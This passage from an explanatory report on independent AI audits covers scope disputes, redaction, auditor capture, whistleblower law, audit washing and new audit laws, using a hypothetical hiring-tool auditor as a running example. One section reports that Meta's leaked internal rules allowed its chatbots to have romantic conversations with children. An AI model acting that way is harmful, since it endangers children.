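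By early December the scope was in dispute as well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six people would spend four months examining training, testing and internal use. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, and an assessor without that right might have had to accept a narrower scope without disclosing it.

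The companies also keep some control over publication. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, a retired professor of internet law, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The board can act on findings about those models, but the public will not know whether there were any.

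Chiodo also objects to giving auditors a desk at the company. Auditors who get a badge and go to staff drinks on Fridays make friends, he says, and then find it hard to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which evaluators come to share the company's outlook. The experiment with accountants suggests that this danger is real, since they tended to favour a client they had never met.

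Close contact has not made METR uncritical, however. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material from Anthropic, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that a certain catastrophic risk was very low. One unfavourable review cannot show how many other judgements friendship has softened, and nobody has measured the effect in AI evaluation. A sensible precaution is to have evaluators inside the company collect the evidence and colleagues who have never visited it write the conclusions.

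The screening tool's auditor could learn much of what she needs in a week at the vendor's office, if she can read the bug tracker and choose which engineers to talk to, so the vendor hardly needs a resident evaluator.

### What leaked documents have shown

Employees sometimes give outsiders information their company withheld. The documents about cross-check came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021. She copied tens of thousands of pages and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

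Some of the pages described Facebook's research on Instagram. According to one 2019 slide, the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Outside researchers had been arguing for years about whether Instagram harmed girls, while the company had studied the question and kept its findings private. Facebook objected that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues. On the other 11 subjects in the survey, such as loneliness, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Facebook was right about the figure, and its objection shows why an auditor who receives one alarming slide should ask for the whole study.

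In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its AI chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. They allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages allowing this were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

A tester posing as a child might have drawn out such a conversation, but Meta could have called it a malfunction. The document proved that staff had permitted such conversations in writing. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with its chief ethicist. A company could truthfully call this an ethics review, so anyone relying on such an approval should ask to read what the reviewers approved.

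### Agreements not to criticise

Leaks are rare partly because employees sign contracts. A confidentiality agreement protects a company's secrets, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the non-disparagement agreement.

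OpenAI later published its policy on internal complaints. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, judged this the most comprehensive public commitment by a leading developer. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no such policy. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises protection from retaliation to employees who raise concerns in good faith. According to its introduction to the document, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, the company also runs an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies.

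A right to speak to an agency does not necessarily cover a conversation with a private auditor. Before the auditor of the screening tool interviews anyone, she should ask the vendor for a written waiver that lets current and former staff answer her questions, regardless of any agreements they have signed. If the vendor refuses, she should say so in her report.

### Whistleblower laws and their gaps

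Whistleblower laws protect people from punishment for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, usually breaches of the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies made this point in an open letter in June 2024 and asked for a right to warn the public about risks that no law yet covers.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Main gap |
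|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of developers of the most powerful models, if their job is to manage the gravest safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Other staff, contractors, and ordinary harms such as bias |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including data protection | Dangerous conduct that is legal |
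| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and substantial, specific dangers to public safety, health or national security | Harms that are neither illegal nor that serious |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines roughly as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but Goyal and colleagues point out that it defines these so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

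SB 53 would not protect an engineer who discovers that the screening tool gives mothers lower scores, because her employer does not develop a leading model and the tool's bias will not kill anyone. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the tool broke discrimination law and reported it to the authorities or a manager. The Senate bill would probably cover her too.

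Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a journalist or an outside auditor. The EU directive protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it lets a company appoint an outside party, which can be an auditor, to receive internal reports. A European vendor could give its auditor that role during the audit, so that employees who spoke to the auditor would be using an official channel.

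### Checking what an insider says

An insider may have seen only part of what happened. When Haugen testified to the Senate in October 2021, Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had said several times that she did not work on the subject in question. These objections were a reason to rely on her documents more than on her account of executives' motives, but they did not discredit the documents, because other people had written them.

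Some insiders also have a grievance. An engineer dismissed by the vendor may exaggerate, but the vendor may have dismissed him because he kept complaining about a real fault. The auditor cannot settle this by judging his character, but she can ask him for details she can check, such as the week he reported the fault and the name of the test that revealed it, and then look for a record of them that he did not supply.

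Neither the vendor nor an insider can waive job applicants' claim to confidentiality. An employee who copies 50,000 CVs to prove that contractors can open them leaks the applicants' data a second time. He would do better to tell the auditor which folder to look in, so that she can check it under her own contract. If only two people knew about the folder, a request for it by name would identify him, so she can ask instead for the access settings on all the vendor's storage. She can also ask the vendor to delete nothing until the audit is over.

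## Reporting the findings and making them count

Once the auditor of the screening tool has finished her tests and interviews, she has to report to people who saw none of the evidence. The retailer will use her report to decide whether to keep the tool, and the vendor will use it to sell the tool to other employers, many of whom will read only one sentence of the report.

### What a usable report states

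Readers need background to interpret a test result. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of what to include, which they compiled from 25 earlier papers and refined in interviews with ten experts. A report should state who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access, time and money they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. It should also explain the auditors' choices, assumptions and limits. For the screening tool, all this could fit on a page:

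| Item | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Scope | Release 4.2 of the tool, with the model it used in March and April; warehouse jobs; CVs in English |
| Choice and payment | The retailer chose the auditor from three firms. The vendor paid a fixed fee into a neutral account before work began |
| Access | The retailer's hiring records and 2,000 test CVs through a recruiter's account. The AI company refused access to the model's activations |
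| Methods | Impact ratios at the retailer's own cutoff; 1,000 pairs of CVs that differed only in the name |
| Result | The tool selected 400 of 2,000 men and 312 of 2,000 women, a ratio of 0.78 (95% range 0.68 to 0.89) |
| Exclusions | No test for bias by age, because the retailer had not recorded it; no tests for leaks |
| Disagreement | The vendor would leave out applicants who abandoned the form halfway, which would raise the ratio to 0.81 |
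| Redactions | The vendor removed two paragraphs on scoring weights as trade secrets. Neither affects the result |
| Expiry | When the vendor changes the model or the scoring scheme, or after 12 months |

Few published reports come close to this. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, from 0 (no information on a point) to 2 (full information). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for who had chosen and paid them. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete. Seven of the 20 came from outside evaluators, and all seven scored 0 on who had chosen and paid the evaluators, the information a reader would most want when checking for a conflict of interest.

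These scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. The scored reports date from 2023 to early 2025. METR's 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, which disclosed its fee, the agreed questions and the limits on its access, would score much better. But rules seldom require such disclosure. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two call for a report of the auditor's access.

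Kalkar and colleagues want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the auditor could not assess. Suppose an audit has ten criteria and the vendor withholds the logs needed to assess three of them. If the tool meets six of the other seven, the vendor can advertise a pass rate of 86%. If the report instead lists six passes, one failure and three criteria not assessed, the vendor has less to gain from withholding the logs.

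They also suggest giving different readers different versions. The company and the body that oversees auditors would get everything, and the public would get a statement of the scope, result and limits. A buyer like the retailer would learn how the model performs in its own hiring without seeing the AI company's trade secrets. The company could dispute a finding, but any unresolved disagreement would stay in the record.

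### How a narrow finding becomes a broad claim

Suppose the same tool did better on office jobs. The auditor writes that in March and April, release 4.2 selected women for office jobs at 0.91 times the rate of men. The vendor announces in a press release that an audit "found no adverse impact on women", omitting the kind of job and the release number. On its website, the vendor then describes the tool as "independently audited for bias", which would be true whatever the audit had found. Finally, a salesman tells an employer with 5,000 warehouse workers that the tool is fair.

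This is audit washing, using a weak or narrow audit to suggest that a product is safe or fair. The audit report can be accurate, and most of the vendor's sentences could be true. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when major risks fall outside an audit's scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter standards could bring it business, but HireVue's announcement of its narrow audit shows that the risk is real.

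A law that requires a narrow audit can make audit washing easier, because companies can then advertise that they comply. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the American advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The centre cites New York City's hiring law as a rule that seems too narrow to change what employers do.

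The auditor can make misuse harder by writing the only sentence the vendor may quote and stating the audit's scope in it. She should also keep the full report on a website she controls, so that any employer can compare the vendor's brochure with it.

### Whether publication changes conduct

The best-known evidence that publishing an audit can change products comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Every program made most of its mistakes on women, especially darker-skinned women, and none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

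In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs. They added programs from two more companies, Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
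| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had improved its program for people with darker skin, which makes it less likely that the improvements followed the audit by coincidence.

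The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody measured their error rates in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% that year, Amazon would have improved by more than IBM without being named. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random, and Microsoft might have improved quickly anyway. The named companies knew which kind of test they had failed and could have tuned their programs to it, so a new set of photographs would have been a better check. Even if a program guesses sex accurately, it may be wrong to use it on job applicants or suspects.

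A regulator could test the effect of publishing audit results. It might audit 40 vendors, publish the results for 20 chosen by lottery, give the other 20 their results in private, and retest all 40 six months later on new CVs. The drawback is that the second group's customers would spend six months using tools the regulator knew were flawed.

Publicity probably had a good chance of working on Microsoft and IBM because customers could compare them on a single number and the companies' engineers knew how to improve it. In Gujarat, the audit reports went to a regulator that could punish the plants. In both cases, the findings reached people who could penalize the company for ignoring them.

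### Who must have an audit, and against what

| Rule | Who must have an audit | Yardstick | Auditor | Access | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026; yearly audits from 2028 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The act's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Materials "reasonably necessary", which the company may allow the auditor to read only on its premises | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
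| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Nobody | Standards that the state has still to develop | Organisations that the state designates; auditors must register from 2029 | None by right | None for going without an audit |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | Nobody; a pilot for volunteers | The state's own risk standards | Up to five approved organisations | None by right | None for staying out |
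| US FRONTIER Act (a bill), yearly audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer's own safety framework | A competent third party with no financial interest | Materials, records, staff and systems | $1 million per violation per day |
| US FRONTIER Act (a bill), review at least every six months | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | A licensed organisation | The same, without redactions | $1 million per violation per day |
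| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nobody, but the European Commission may evaluate a model | The act's duties | The Commission or experts it appoints | The model, including its source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | Nobody; the provider assesses itself | The act's requirements for high-risk systems | The provider | Authorities can demand documents | As above |
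| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, every year | The act's duties | An independent organisation that has not recently sold the company related services | All relevant data and premises | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. California and New York also regulate these companies but don't require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

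The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) mainly requires the auditor to check whether a developer has kept its own promises. Each developer writes a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which includes following that framework. A developer could promise very little, do all of it and get a favourable report. Developers can also be penalised for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to make vague promises.

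The law makes the audit report more useful than most. The auditor must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information reviewed. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify what it removed. But the state's emergency agency and attorney general normally get the same redacted copy, so they may be unable to judge whether a redaction hid something important. The first penalty for the smallest developer the law covers could be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

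The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a second check for the largest developers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, one auditor certifies that a developer follows its framework, while an independent verification organisation (IVO) assesses whether following it would reduce catastrophic risk enough. If a vendor promised to test its hiring tool for bias every three years, the first auditor would check that the tests happened on schedule, and the IVO would assess whether every three years was often enough.

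The bill's standard for the IVO is hard to apply. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from hiring records, but has no comparable way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a cyberattack that kills people.

The bill is stronger on findings that go out of date. If an IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it would have seven days to report this to the government. The government could also order a new assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a result.

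LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has since backed parts of the bill, the company's first support for a federal audit requirement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the Illinois act among the state laws the bill would restrict, so Congress could block the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. The bill would preserve state rules on how companies use AI, which would probably include New York City's audits of hiring tools.

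California has started by regulating the auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first of two laws, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026. Under this law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a state agency is to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs). CalMatters notes that the second law, AB 1405, gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to open a register of AI auditors. That law also bars anyone not registered from offering an AI audit. Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor.

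In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in a civil case. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it could weaken the cases of people they have harmed. If an approved organisation missed a bias in the screening tool, the vendor could cite the organisation's finding against a rejected applicant who sued.

The EU has the most experience with compulsory audits in this field, but mainly audits of online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform whose audit is not fully favourable has a month to set out what it will change or explain why it will not. X left Grok out of its risk reports despite these audits. Under the AI Act, a vendor selling a CV-screening tool in Europe would normally assess its own tool. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December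 2027, so a buyer should check when they take effect before relying on them.

### The White House accord and the December pledge

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which AI companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

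The accord also had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and there is still no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on the last day with a firm that also sells its products.

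Another problem is that the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, a month after the auditors are due to arrive. An auditor with no standards to apply may end up helping to write them, and would then be checking its own work. Desai describes a similar conflict, in which a firm assesses controls it helped to design.

Outsiders can still check the pledge in January by looking for each auditor's name, its other business with the company, the questions it will answer and the date of its first report. Publishing only the name would commit a company to very little.

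### Where self-assessment is enough

Most uses of AI do not justify the cost of an outside audit. Kalkar and colleagues would first ask whether a particular use needs an evaluation, and then whether an outsider has to conduct it. They would consider how severe and reversible the possible harm is, how sensitive the data is, how much the system does without a person, and whether the people affected can challenge a decision. Sometimes a company's own tests, or compliance with existing industry rules, will be enough.

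Self-assessment is a poor safeguard when outsiders cannot see a failure and the company gains by keeping quiet about it. A mother whom the screening tool wrongly rejects cannot see the error, and the vendor may lose customers by admitting it. The vendor's own tests are usually enough when the retailer's managers use a model to draft emails, because they read each draft and can correct mistakes before anyone is harmed.

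California's SB 53, which covers leading developers and protects whistleblowers, takes a middle course. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law leaves companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. This avoids setting detailed rules too early for technology that changes within months. But the state needs people who can tell a sound claim from a weak one, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

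### Checking the auditors

A register is the cheapest way to oversee auditors. California's will let people report misconduct, so an employer could learn that an audit firm had a history of complaints. According to CIO Dive, the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. At a hearing on an earlier draft, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called a register premature because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. Citizen Portal quotes her warning that it would "breed distrust". Her objection is reasonable, even though the chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, because customers may take a state listing as proof of skill.

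Accreditation and licensing can test that skill. Kalkar and colleagues propose examinations like those for forensic laboratories, in which evaluators have to design a test, interpret its results and recognise when the evidence supports no conclusion. An examiner could plant a bias in a screening tool for evaluators to find, but this would only test whether they can find kinds of bias that are already known.

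Back-checks have the best evidence behind them because they were part of the Gujarat reforms. The FRONTIER Act would allow repeat assessments but not require them, and the developer would still choose and pay its licensed IVO. Occasional checks at an official's discretion are likely to have less effect than Gujarat's routine ones.

Liability can punish a bad auditor after harm occurs. Investors can sue accountants who approve false accounts, but the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all claims over a catastrophe. The only exception would be wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a good argument for some protection, because few firms would risk liability for a catastrophe that could cost far more than they own, but near-total immunity would also protect careless auditors.

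Under the bill, the main risk for a careless IVO would be losing its licence. This could happen if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The rule encourages IVOs to be thorough, but also to list every weakness they can imagine. A report with 200 warnings would protect the IVO, but the developer would have to guess which few matter.

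### Objections to compulsory audits

A law requiring every company to have an audit would burden small companies more than large ones. Desai, who favours audits, warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller developers. An audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 10% to 20% of revenue for a vendor with $3 million in revenue and about 0.1% for a developer with $500 million. Auditing a hiring tool should cost much less, but many of the costs don't shrink with the size of the company. Illinois avoids the problem by exempting small developers, but this leaves their products unaudited.

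A shortage of experts is harder to solve. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, and worry that people with similar training and social ties will overlook the same risks. A law that demands more audits than these people can carry out will lead to rushed audits. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this. It would give the largest developers a year to hire an IVO, and the year would start only when the government had licensed one with room for more work. Federal auditors would also report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

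Another objection is that the tests are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, or to predict how people will use a system. Companies may also keep preparing for a compulsory test long after researchers have found a better one. These problems are a strong reason to let auditors change their methods and report that the evidence is insufficient, but a weaker reason to wait, since auditors can already calculate impact ratios, check security controls and compare a company's promises with its records.

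The most serious objection to the new laws is that they cover only catastrophic risk. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act use the same thresholds for deaths and damage as California's SB 53. A screening tool could wrongly reject 100,000 mothers over several years and neither law would apply. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this focus lets developers set the agenda and neglects more common harms, which appear only when an organisation uses a model.

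Supporters can reply that discrimination and privacy laws already cover everyday harm, whereas nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe. But those laws depend on someone discovering the harm, and a rejected applicant rarely can. Connecticut's pilot examines complete systems against the state's own standards of harm, and could show whether outside verification works for products like the screening tool. However, the pilot is voluntary, so it will probably attract the companies with least to hide.

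The retailer can write consequences into its own contract by borrowing the FRONTIER Act's timetable. The vendor would have 14 days to answer each finding in writing, and the auditor would have another seven days to judge whether the answer was adequate. If the answer was inadequate, the retailer would stop using the tool for warehouse jobs until the vendor fixed the fault and the auditor retested the tool on new CVs.
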